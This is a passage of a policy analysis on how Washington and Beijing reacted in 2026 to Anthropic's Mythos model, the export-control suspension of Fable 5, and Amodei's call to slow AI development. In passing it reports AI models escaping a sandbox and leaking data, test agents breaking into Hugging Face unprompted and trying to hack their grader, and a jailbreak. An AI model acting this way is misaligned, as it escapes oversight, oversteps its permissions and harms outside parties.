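Softening the rules to catch up was a form of racing, but ChatGPT was only one of the pressures on Beijing. Economic growth had fallen to 3.1 per cent in 2022, youth unemployment reached 21.3 per cent in June 2023, and Washington had restricted sales of advanced chips a month before ChatGPT appeared. Beijing might well have regulated a promising industry lightly even without ChatGPT.

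DeepSeek-R1 had a different effect because the impressive system was Chinese. After its release in early 2025, Chinese leaders invited AI pioneers to high-level party meetings, and local governments and state-owned companies rushed to adopt DeepSeek's models. Provincial authorities also reportedly screened the company's potential investors, and some employees reportedly surrendered their passports. New rules required companies to label AI-generated content. Sixteen Chinese companies announced safety commitments, and a new association presented itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

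Singer and Sheehan see a cycle in which Chinese leaders loosen their control of technology companies when they feel behind and tighten it when they feel strong. That control is mostly over information, data and people. None of the measures after DeepSeek-R1 limited how fast a company could train its next model, so a confident Beijing would not necessarily accept restraint. Singer and Sheehan were unsure whether the cycle would continue, because by 2025 the technology was doing well but the economy was not.

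### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, the company reported that the model was particularly strong in cybersecurity and that some of its abilities had emerged from general improvements rather than deliberate training. Mythos had found and fixed a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used media program. It had also escaped from a sandbox, a restricted environment for testing software, and leaked information to the internet.

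Anthropic kept Claude Mythos from the general public. Its Project Glasswing gave a limited version to a small group, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, so they could repair their systems first. Most of the flaws Mythos had found were still unfixed, and a public release would have given attackers the same tool as defenders.

The limited release also had a commercial side. Anthropic promised $100 million of free use, after which approved partners would pay $25 per million tokens (small pieces of text) fed into the model and $125 per million it produced. Cyber Zen Heart, a Chinese technology commentator whose work ChinaTalk translated, thought Anthropic limited the release both out of real concern about safety and to show how much it could charge. Within weeks, Axios reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos' abilities, which made it harder to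 dismiss the whole announcement as publicity before a stock market listing, as some readers had.

Limiting the release did not slow development. By June Anthropic had launched two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### Washington in April and May

The Trump administration had spent its first year removing AI rules. On his first day in office, Trump cancelled an order by President Biden that had asked developers to run safety evaluations. A few weeks later, in a Paris speech, Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and said building was the way to win the future. The administration also had poor relations with Anthropic. In February 2026 the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk because it would not waive its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

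Mythos changed the administration's attitude to both AI rules and Anthropic. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reports that the White House began writing guidance to let agencies get around the Pentagon's label and use Anthropic's new models. In late April, White House officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for overseeing powerful models. The options included a formal government review before release, though some officials wanted only early access, without the power to block a release. In early May, the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models.

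These officials wanted to use the models, see them early and repair the networks the models could break into. Nobody is reported to have proposed limiting training. According to Axios, beating China remained an "existential priority" for the White House.

### The signing that Trump called off

By the third week of May, the administration had an executive order on AI and cybersecurity ready. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) traces the order to worry about systems like Mythos and describes a voluntary framework under which companies would share new models with the government before releasing them. Trump was due to sign it in the Oval Office on 21 May but postponed the signing hours before the ceremony.

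Trump explained to reporters the same day that the United States was leading China and everybody else, and that he did not want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead" (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*, Associated Press). This is unusually direct evidence that rivalry weakened a safety measure. Officials had drafted a response after a demonstration alarmed the government, and the president withdrew it, citing China.

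The signing may also have been called off for other reasons. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) reports that, according to some people familiar with the plans, several technology chief executives could not attend. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had also become involved shortly before the cancellation. But the scheduling problem does not explain why the text then changed. According to a Washington lobbying firm's comparison of the two versions, BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer passed it to other trusted partners. The signed order lowered that limit to 30 days, though some people in the industry had wanted 14.

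Fear of China and pressure from companies both favoured a shorter wait, so the text alone cannot show which mattered more. Trump's decision counts as racing because he refused a delay to stay ahead. It was a small act of racing, however, because the draft was voluntary and would have delayed releases but not training.

### The order of 2 June

Trump signed the narrower version on 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives agencies 60 days to develop secret tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects government networks, then decides which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners,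 which the government helps them choose. The order says that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence or permit for new models. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, Sacks pushed for that sentence and won the 30-day limit and the voluntary design against officials who wanted compulsory testing.

Most of the other provisions concern defence. Agencies must strengthen their own networks and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better tools. The Treasury sets up a clearinghouse through which government and companies coordinate finding software flaws and distributing repairs. In Ferren and Nguyen's *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations describes this as an attempt to create a period when defenders have the best tools and adversaries do not. He doubts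 it will last long. Finding flaws is often easier than fixing them, many small organisations struggle to install repairs, and the government had cut its own cybersecurity staff.

The White House executive order is neither restraint nor racing, because a company that takes part can keep training its next model while it waits. Joe O'Brien, quoted in Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, points to another gap, the models that companies use to speed up their own research and may never release. He wanted the NSA to consider them explicitly.

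The order could even help the United States compete. It refers to "our global AI dominance", and the government would learn the offensive limits of each new model before the public did. In *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, by deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues, Jen Roberts argues that this knowledge would give American cyber operations a significant advantage over time. Nitansha Bansal, also a contributor, thinks the order may mark a formal move from innovation "at all costs" to innovation "with caution". She is right that the administration had changed its position since Vance's speech in Paris. It had accepted early knowledge of what companies were building, but the order gave it no authority to make them wait.

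Officials had seen that Mythos was very capable and that it had escaped its sandbox, but the policy they wrote deals almost entirely with its capability. The tests and the definition of a covered model concern hacking. Theo Bearman, also at IAPS, wanted them to include biological and chemical dangers and the ability of AI to automate AI research.

### The limits on foreign access

The government used much stronger powers ten days later. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred every foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that the only way to comply was to switch both models off for everyone, which it did that night.

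The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials seemed to have learned of a jailbreak, a way to get round a model's safeguards. Anthropic had seen a demonstration of the technique exposing a few minor, known flaws, and said other public models could find them too. Government testers had helped examine Fable's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic argued that no company could release a new model if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

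The Commerce Department lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began to restore access the next day. The company had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave a broader account, writing that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

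This step came closer to restraint in its effects than anything else Washington did in these months, because it took two of the world's most capable models out of use for more than two weeks. But its stated purpose was to keep the models from foreigners, and it did not stop Anthropic from training a successor. The ban on foreign staff may have slowed some of the company's research, but only as a side effect. The step is better described as denial, the policy of keeping a dangerous tool from enemies.

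The directive also showed companies that the government could compel them even under a voluntary system. OpenAI delayed its next model, Sol, after consulting the government, and Axios' *Three big AI trends collide* puts "voluntary" in quotation marks when describing the delay. An American official told Axios that the controls had been effective in making Anthropic work with the administration. By July officials were discussing a permanent body to vet new models, possibly with other countries as members. Trump was still hesitant in August, saying that he was considering tighter controls but did not want restrictions that meant "we come in second to China".

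### How Mythos looked from China

Chinese commentators mostly believed Anthropic's claims. ChinaTalk translated a selection of their commentary in April and found the mood closer to grudging respect than to cynicism, even though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is known for his hard line on China. One entrepreneurs' magazine defended the decision to withhold the model. An anonymous security researcher thought the model mattered mainly because it would let people with little skill carry out attacks that used to take experts months.

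An article in Founder Park, a publication for startup founders, warned that China's way of catching up is under threat if the best American models stay private, because Chinese laboratories can no longer train on the models' output or even find out how the models solve problems. The article imagined an AI company that stops selling its best model and instead charges for protection from it.

Analysts in China for IDC, a consulting firm, made the most openly strategic argument. Glasswing members could use Mythos to find and repair flaws in their systems. Chinese banks, power companies and hospitals run much of the same software, but Chinese security firms had no access to the model or the repair guidance, so they would have to find the flaws themselves while attackers improved. On this view, a defensive project in California makes China less safe, which is how a security dilemma begins. The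 analysts wanted China to build its own capability and did not call for anyone to slow down.

These writers do not speak for the government, and evidence of officials' views is thinner and comes from unnamed people. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*, which retells a Bloomberg report from August, says that officials in Beijing feared Mythos could become an offensive cyber weapon and resented being unable to use it even for ordinary purposes. They were preparing possible countermeasures, including sanctions on American AI companies, in case Washington acted first. Sanctions on Anthropic would have been largely symbolic because it does no business in China. China had done something similar in June, when it placed export controls on two American rare-earth companies after the Pentagon put Alibaba and BYD on a list of firms linked to the Chinese military.

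### The push to match it

Chinese companies did talk about catching up. In June, Jie Tang, a co-founder of Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), told Elon Musk in a public exchange that China would have a model as good as Mythos before the end of the year. Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July and narrowed the gap, though in the British and American tests it was still well short of the best American models at hacking. The companies were already competing before April, but Mythos gave them a specific model to match. Neither Tang's forecast nor Kimi K3 proves that the Chinese state had ordered them to hurry.

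On 7 July Reuters reported that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign use of the country's most advanced models. Later that month Xi Jinping told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI must "always remain under human control", and also praised openness. Leaders of Chinese laboratories at the conference said they had felt no government pressure to stop publishing their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026).

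Under Singer and Sheehan's cycle, China would loosen its rules after a foreign breakthrough, as in 2023. Limits on exports could still fit this pattern, since they would leave Chinese developers free to build at home. China already requires companies to have models evaluated before release, but it designed that system around political content. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, written in July, one contributor observed that the government did not seem to check new models for dangerous hacking or biological abilities, and that Kimi K3 had come out without close scrutiny.

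The same article sets out three fictional scenarios for the day a Chinese company builds its own Mythos. In the first, the company publishes the model freely. In the second, trusted ministries and firms get it first, and in the third, the state keeps it secret. Three of the contributors thought secrecy the least likely outcome, at 10 to 20 per cent, while Irene Zhang thought it the most likely, at 45 per cent. All three scenarios are about who may use the model, and China does not respond by stopping development in any of them.

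### A reason to talk

Mythos also helped bring AI back into official talks between America and China. Their governments had held only one formal dialogue on the subject, in Geneva in May 2024, where the Americans wanted to discuss misuse and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. On 24 April 2026, less than three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, an American Treasury official said that AI, including safety and threats from non-state groups, would be on the agenda when Trump met Xi. They discussed AI guardrails at their summit in Beijing in May.

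Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* argues that the model was an important reason for this. China's strength in AI, usually given as the reason to race, gave Washington two reasons to negotiate. Any review that delayed American releases would help Chinese companies catch up, so American officials would want China to slow down too. And if the United States restricted such models while China published equivalents, criminals and terrorists would use the Chinese ones. That could happen soon, since Amodei had recently estimated that China was six to twelve months behind Mythos.

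The article is an informed interpretation by a participant in unofficial talks, and it does not quote the officials who made the decision. It gives more detail about Chinese doubts. Many Chinese analysts ask how they can trust a safety proposal from a country that is also cutting off their chip supply. Some see a pattern in which Washington offers guardrails when its lead is small and applies pressure when its lead is large. Others ask why the Americans do not regulate their own companies first. A serious inspection to verify compliance would require access to a model's weights, code and training data, and Chinese experts fear that inspectors would use that access to spy. They also worry that a later president or Congress would abandon whatever this administration signed.

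The US and Chinese governments still wanted to talk in August, when Chinese officials were hoping for a "win-win" tone before Xi's visit to the United States in September. Fear of Mythos had made talks more attractive to both governments. But an offer to talk commits a government to little, and by then neither had offered to delay any of its own models.

### Would a state project have done more?

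Before Mythos, the writer Benjamin Todd spent two weeks talking to people in China and reported that Chinese AI companies were capable but lacked the money and official commitment for an all-out effort. When he asked what might prompt the government to make that commitment, most people did not know. One suggestion was that a high-profile AI project run by the American state would do it fastest, especially if its declared goal was American dominance. Todd concluded that a "Manhattan Project" for AI could defeat its own purpose, and that Americans who wanted to keep their lead would do better not to announce one.

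Mythos was a partial test of this idea. It was a striking display of American power, but no government had commissioned it, and its maker was in a public quarrel with the Pentagon. By the end of August no Chinese crash programme had become visible, which fits the view that an impressive product alone is not enough to prompt one. The more interesting half of the prediction remains untested, because Washington had not launched a state project.

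The distinction was also becoming harder to see from Beijing. By late June, the NSA was to decide which models mattered, the government was to help choose who received them first, and the commerce secretary was talking about a private model's alignment with national interests. Chinese military researchers had treated even AlphaGo's victories as a sign of American state power, so they may have drawn conclusions about Mythos without waiting for a formal project.

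China may also have responded in secret. Zhang notes that China kept its nuclear weapons and satellite programme highly classified in the early years, and that outsiders have no reliable estimate of how much computing power the country has for AI. Stalin's order of August 1945 became public only much later. Five months of apparent calm in Beijing is therefore weak evidence that nobody gave a similar order.

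### Before and after

| Policy | Before April 2026 | By the end of August 2026 | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| American goal | Stay ahead of China | Stay ahead of China | None |
| American testing of new models | Voluntary, led by a civilian body | Voluntary, with secret tests and a larger role for the NSA | Oversight |
| American control of access to models | Mainly limits on chips | Two models barred to foreigners, then released | Denial, temporary |
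| Chinese rules for new models | Registration and checks on content | The same, with limits on foreign use reportedly under discussion | Possible denial |
| Chinese state project to build frontier AI | None visible | None visible | None visible |
| Talks between the two governments | One formal round, in 2024 | Back on the leaders' agenda | Diplomacy |
| Limits on training frontier models | None in either country | None in either country | None |

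The first row gives the main reason not to treat Mythos as the cause of a race. In January 2025, officials around President Biden were already judging every move by whether it would keep China from winning, according to Transformer, which drew on reporting from the time. Trump's administration kept that goal but dropped most of the accompanying safety policy. The Wire China described the zero-sum view of AI as central to the administration's rhetoric, and added that China did not appear to be racing towards AGI.

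Caution rose after April from a very low level, but the belief in a race limited how far it could go, most clearly on 21 May. Mythos therefore supports a weaker claim than that visible power makes governments race. A government that already believes it is in a race may respond to a frightening system with safety measures, but it will tend to reject those that could slow it down.

Even this is uncertain, because nobody can observe what Washington would have done if Anthropic had said nothing. GPT-5.5 reached a similar level within weeks, so officials would probably have faced the same questions by May. Several officials told Axios that Mythos had been a wake-up call, which is good evidence that it affected them, but people who already wanted more oversight also had a reason to say so. Ferren saw an administration divided between those who wanted to race ahead, those who wanted to put AI under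 government control for military use, and those who wanted to reduce its dangers. Each group could cite Mythos to support its existing position. From late July, the incidents in which AI agents attacked real companies gave the third group a different kind of evidence, so it is even harder to attribute policy after that date to Mythos alone.

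## How governments reacted to runaway agents and calls to slow down

In the summer of 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. Similar but less serious incidents happened at other laboratories, including Anthropic, and several laboratories paused some of their work.

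Mythos had mainly shown officials what an AI system could do for its owner, whereas the agents showed that an owner could lose control of one. No foreign government was behind the break-ins, so officials could not easily blame an enemy. If visible danger ever makes governments hold back, it had a good chance of doing so here. But nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, so we can learn more from the incidents about how governments respond to a warning than about how they would respond to a disaster.

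Other alarming news about AI came out at the same time. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin mentions an Anthropic report about users who had tried to get Claude's help with research that could aid bioweapons. He also mentions Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher who warned in September that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Politicians who spoke about AI that month were reacting to all of this, so nobody can isolate the effect of the break-ins.

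### Amodei's plan

On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. He had seen little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). Second, the agents at OpenAI had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He worries that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

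He uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm that they have. Training would continue, so pacing is much milder than a halt.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same ongoing access as its employees. The evaluators would report incidents and check whether the company keeps its safety promises, including during training. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where such agreements are legally difficult. Third, the democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, especially China's.

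Embedded evaluators would help reassure OpenAI about Anthropic, but they would do less to reassure the Chinese government, which has no reason to trust an American evaluator in an American lab and would probably want its own inspectors.

*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), an article in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, describes several levels of agreement with China that Amodei considers. The easiest would ban certain dangerous uses of AI. More ambitious ones would test models for acute risks, set up a global standards body, or limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. Amodei thinks a broad limit on the rate of AI development would be much harder to reach, because a government that cheated could gain so much. He wants any agreement to have strong verification, or to be narrow enough that breaking it would not give the cheater an existential military advantage. Aschenbrenner used nearly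 the same reasoning to dismiss a safety treaty altogether.

Within a day, the leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google's AI work agreed with Amodei. Martin thinks the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, in which none wants to slow down without some assurance that the others will not take advantage. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had taken the opposite position a month earlier. The Patriot Post's *AI* (2026), a conservative commentary, quotes him as warning that a policy slowing American releases "even by a month" could endanger American leadership.

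### How much slowing a lead can pay for

Amodei argues that American companies can safely slow down only by as much as they lead China. If they slow down more, Chinese projects could overtake them. In a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei says these projects would run the risks that American companies were trying to avoid. Even if nothing went wrong, he says, China would then be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

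The American lead therefore limits how much extra time a slowdown can give to safety work. Suppose Chinese laboratories are seven months behind and keep up their present speed. If American laboratories halve their speed, the Chinese catch up after 14 months. In that time the Americans make the progress that would normally take seven months, so they gain seven extra months for safety work. A gentler slowdown would last longer but gain no more than seven months by the time China caught up.

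Amodei hopes for "even an extra year or two", which is five to 17 months more than such a lead allows. To make up the difference, he wants the United States and its allies to hold China back by restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, stopping smuggling, closing off remote access to data centres and preventing the theft of models. He believes this would widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years. But he fears a dangerous swarm within a year, so the first and most urgent part of the slowdown would have to rely largely on the existing lead.

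The calculation assumes that Chinese laboratories would keep their speed if American ones slowed down. ChinaTalk doubts this because the Chinese laboratories gain so much from following closely. If following is worth six months to them, and American companies held back new models for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the true gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or on using AI in research would use up part of the American lead, but probably not all of it. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States might be able to regulate its own companies without first reaching an agreement with China.

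*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, reaches a similar conclusion by measuring the lead differently. The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. As AI improves, computing power increasingly does the work of people, so the side with more of it can run more AI researchers, more experiments and more AI workers in the economy or the armed forces. The American advantage would then be larger than a seven-month gap between models suggests. Parrack adds that this could fail if China pooled its computing power while American companies kept theirs separate, if export controls broke down, or if the United States misjudged the gap and lost its lead by accident.

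If ChinaTalk and Parrack are right, the United States could start slowing down before widening its lead. The part of Amodei's plan that most angered Beijing would then be unnecessary, at least for a modest slowdown. For a long one, Lifland (2026) thinks a deal with China is probably required. Writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, he argues that researchers will need many years to learn how to control superintelligence, and no American lead is that long.

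### How the lead looks to a rival

Amodei wants a large American lead as a safety margin, but a rival may see it as a threat. Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, says that an overwhelming American lead could look to China "like a closing window". He cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if American companies seemed to be nearing AGI, China might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort. China would have most reason to act before the lead became permanent, which is also when the United States would be relying on that lead to give it time to slow down.

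Game theory partly supports this objection. A very wide gap can calm a race, as in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, but it can also make sabotage more tempting. A wider American lead might therefore make China less likely to cut corners on its own AI and more likely to attack America's. The outcome would depend partly on whether Beijing believed Washington would use its lead to work on safety. Amodei can promise this only for Anthropic, and he will not decide how the American government uses a military advantage.

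Bauschard also questions what the lead would consist of. A country can be ahead in solving mathematical problems and behind in building drones, and drones may matter more in a war. Kumari reports that, by one measure, Chinese models can handle about 75 per cent of the engineering tasks that a tracking company follows, at roughly a fifth of the cost of American models. A government that mainly wanted AI in its factories might feel little pressure from a better American model, though it could still be frightened by one that might disable its defences.

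Another of Bauschard's criticisms is less fair. He says Amodei warns that AI may escape human control but assumes that Chinese AI will obey the state that owns it. In the passage Bauschard quotes, however, Amodei says that Chinese projects might lose control of their AI and that they would be dangerous even if they did not.

### The answers from Washington

President Trump rejected the slowdown within days. "We could put guardrails," he said the weekend Amodei's essay appeared, but he complained that "very negative forces" were warning of dangers that would not happen. According to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, he then called warnings of an AI threat a "sick conspiracy" on Truth Social. He wrote that "the only one that is happy about it is China" and added, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

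A group of Democrats in Congress asked Mike Johnson, the Republican House speaker, to delay a coming recess so that Congress could pass safeguards. Johnson replied that if the United States rushed rules into law it "will lose the race to China", which he called "a threat to every single American". Republican Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese killer robots."

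Johnson and Cruz both named China, not the AI, as the threat, as the argument from unilateral disarmament predicts. Cruz even accepted the frightening premise about robots and asked only who would own them. His preference for American robots makes sense if they obey Americans, but the summer's incidents had given people reason to doubt that, because an American company's agents had attacked another company without orders. Trump's answer differed in that he denied the danger was real, so it is weaker evidence of how leaders behave when they believe in loss of control and also fear a rival.

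Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that American officials see AI as risky, but that their first concern with China is technological competition. That seems right, and it would explain why the White House kept talking to Beijing about AI risks while the president mocked the warnings at home.

Some members of Congress wanted much more than safeguards. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay saying he found it "hard to imagine" humans keeping control of AI a thousand times smarter than themselves. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared the essay and called on Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency, and ban artificial superintelligence". She wrote that this could not wait until 2027, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Democrats were in the minority in September and needed Republican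 votes to pass either safeguards or a pause.

### Why Beijing saw an attempt to keep it behind

China's leaders had publicly accepted that AI might escape control. Xi Jinping warned of a "loss of control" in June 2026, before the break-ins became known, and repeated the theme in July. Yet his government rejected calls for a slowdown, which Leia Wang says it saw as an American effort "to assert its technological dominance". After Amodei called for democracies to keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible", China's Foreign Ministry replied that "narratives of threat … serve only to disrupt the process of global AI governance".

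This reading does not require much suspicion, because if two countries slow down by the same amount, the one in front stays in front. Amodei's plan would go further by restricting China's access to chips while asking it to cooperate later. Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026) reports the response of Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, told the newspaper that Amodei contradicts himself by saying that pacing needs China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead over it. Another Global Times comment, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described the plan as a way to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology".

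Amodei's two aims are logically compatible, since a country can want both a strong bargaining position and a bargain. He hopes the lead will give the democracies "breathing room". But China would have to accept a weaker position now in return for talks later. The Soviet Union rejected a similar sequence in the Baruch Plan, and the two sides reached the 1972 agreements only when they were roughly equal.

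Anthropic's record also made it an unlikely messenger. Its *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* had already argued that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Amodei told CBS News in September that he has "a hawkish position on China". Shultz (2026), who cites the remark in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses him of agitating for an AI Cold War. Lorenzo Falcucci, a policy adviser, makes a milder complaint in a letter to Singapore's Straits Times. He thinks Amodei may be right about export controls but that it is unrealistic to call China a "grave danger" and expect it to negotiate. Falcucci would begin with what both countries stand to lose.

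Commentary in a party newspaper shows the official line, but not what Chinese leaders say in private. Even leaders who wanted a mutual slowdown would have had reason to denounce a proposal that came with tighter chip controls. The commentary is therefore good evidence that Beijing would not accept Amodei's package, but weaker evidence of how it would respond to an offer without the controls.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, law professor Peter Salib (2026) argues that China will not sign a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to threaten to throttle China's AI development to get a mutual deal. The threat can help only if Washington is willing to withdraw it once China agrees. Amodei wants the United States to keep export controls in place while it negotiates, which gives China less to gain by agreeing.

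Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, doubts that a coordinated slowdown is the right way to approach China. She recommends easier subjects, such as cybersecurity practices, preventing terrorists from misusing AI, and technical talks between lower-level officials. Carnegie's Matt Sheehan suggests that the two countries could work on safety in parallel, each doing what it thinks its own security requires, regardless of what the other does. Neither proposal requires the countries to trust each other, because neither asks them to slow down.

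### What the two governments agreed

Xi visited Washington in the last week of September. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress had urged the two governments to discuss a slowdown. The White House announced a more modest plan late on 25 September. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the two countries would hold a regular dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI, with the next meeting by November, and open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House added that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or "SI", Trump's preferred term.

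After the summer's break-ins, both governments could easily imagine needing such a channel. But the announcement did not specify which incidents would call for a warning or what each side would have to disclose. A government can report only what its own companies have noticed and told it, so the channel would work much better if laboratories had to report incidents to their own governments.

On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary accord with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, but no law enforces it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) counts the accord as support for steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Gizmodo reports that in early October Trump also put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Both measures suggest that Trump does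 not see AI warnings as only a conspiracy, but neither slows a company down.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had prepared the incident channel with Chinese officials, set out the American aims in a speech on 10 November. He said nobody should have illusions about the two countries' differences on AI. Mint reports that he wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings, share good methods for testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and give each side a direct way to warn the other of serious incidents. His list resembles Ng's, and both leave out the speed of development.

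Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, their third meeting that year. Bessent later told CNBC that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The written statements released after the talks did not include this, so the public has only his account.

The understanding could matter if both armies followed it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces have wanted AI to decide and act faster than their opponents. Waiting for a person takes time, so following the rule would be a real military disadvantage. Compliance would also be very hard to check, because satellite images can't show whether an officer thought about a machine's recommendation or approved it in two seconds. Liao expects commanders under wartime pressure to come to rely on the machine unless someone clearly defines which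 decisions belong to people.

Even if perfectly enforced, the rule would cover only the use of AI in war. Nothing Bessent described would have prevented the agents from escaping a company's test. At the same summit, Trump called superintelligence "almost completely good" but said that it had "some bad elements" and that "we have to be careful". He has also promised to oppose any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle it.

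### Compared with the spring

American and Chinese officials had achieved much more in their talks by the end of November than they had by May. They had put AI on the leaders' agenda in the spring. In the autumn they created a named dialogue and an incident channel, and their leaders reportedly reached an understanding about weapons. Trump, who had balked at a voluntary testing order in May, was now asking companies to accept outside auditors.

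Neither state limited the pace of development. The June order and the September accord both left companies free to train new models. The only direct restraint came from the laboratories, which had voluntarily paused some work and could resume it.

The Cold War offers some reason for patience, since the 1963 test ban came less than two months after the hotline agreement. But the two sides had negotiated the ban for years, and each could check the other's compliance from a distance. In November 2026 there was no comparable draft agreement to slow AI, and neither president had asked for one.

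In Part 2 of his essay, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed American legislation based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The last two would be real restraint if Congress adopted them. He praised the incident channel in a footnote but still wanted export controls. He called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build it first.

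### Why neither government slowed down

The simplest explanation is that governments already saw AI as a race and fitted the new danger into it. Johnson's and Cruz's statements support this most directly, since they gave China as the reason to reject or fear delay. Amodei reasoned partly in this way too. He had just concluded that AI was advancing too fast to be safe, yet he would let China's distance behind America decide how much the Americans could slow down. The idea of a race was already old in Washington, and a failure of control that hurt nobody was not enough to overcome it.

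A more hopeful account is that cooperation has begun and needs time. Rivals often start with contacts that require little of either side, and officials might learn to believe each other by reporting accidents through a shared channel. The autumn's agreements fit this account, but they fit the first one equally well, because two governments that intend to race also benefit from avoiding an accidental war. An agreement that slowed one of them down would favor the hopeful account, but so far there has been none. Smaller signs of progress would be published rules for when to use the incident channel, or a government using it to admit an embarrassing failure.

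Distrust of the laboratories also influenced the response. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had spoken of a potential market worth $30 trillion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and asks why the industry should police itself. Liu Shaoshan, a Chinese AI researcher who once worked with Amodei, told Global Times that technology companies have a short-term incentive to make AI look more powerful and mysterious than it is. Critics in both countries could therefore dismiss the warning as advertising or as an attempt to hold back competitors.

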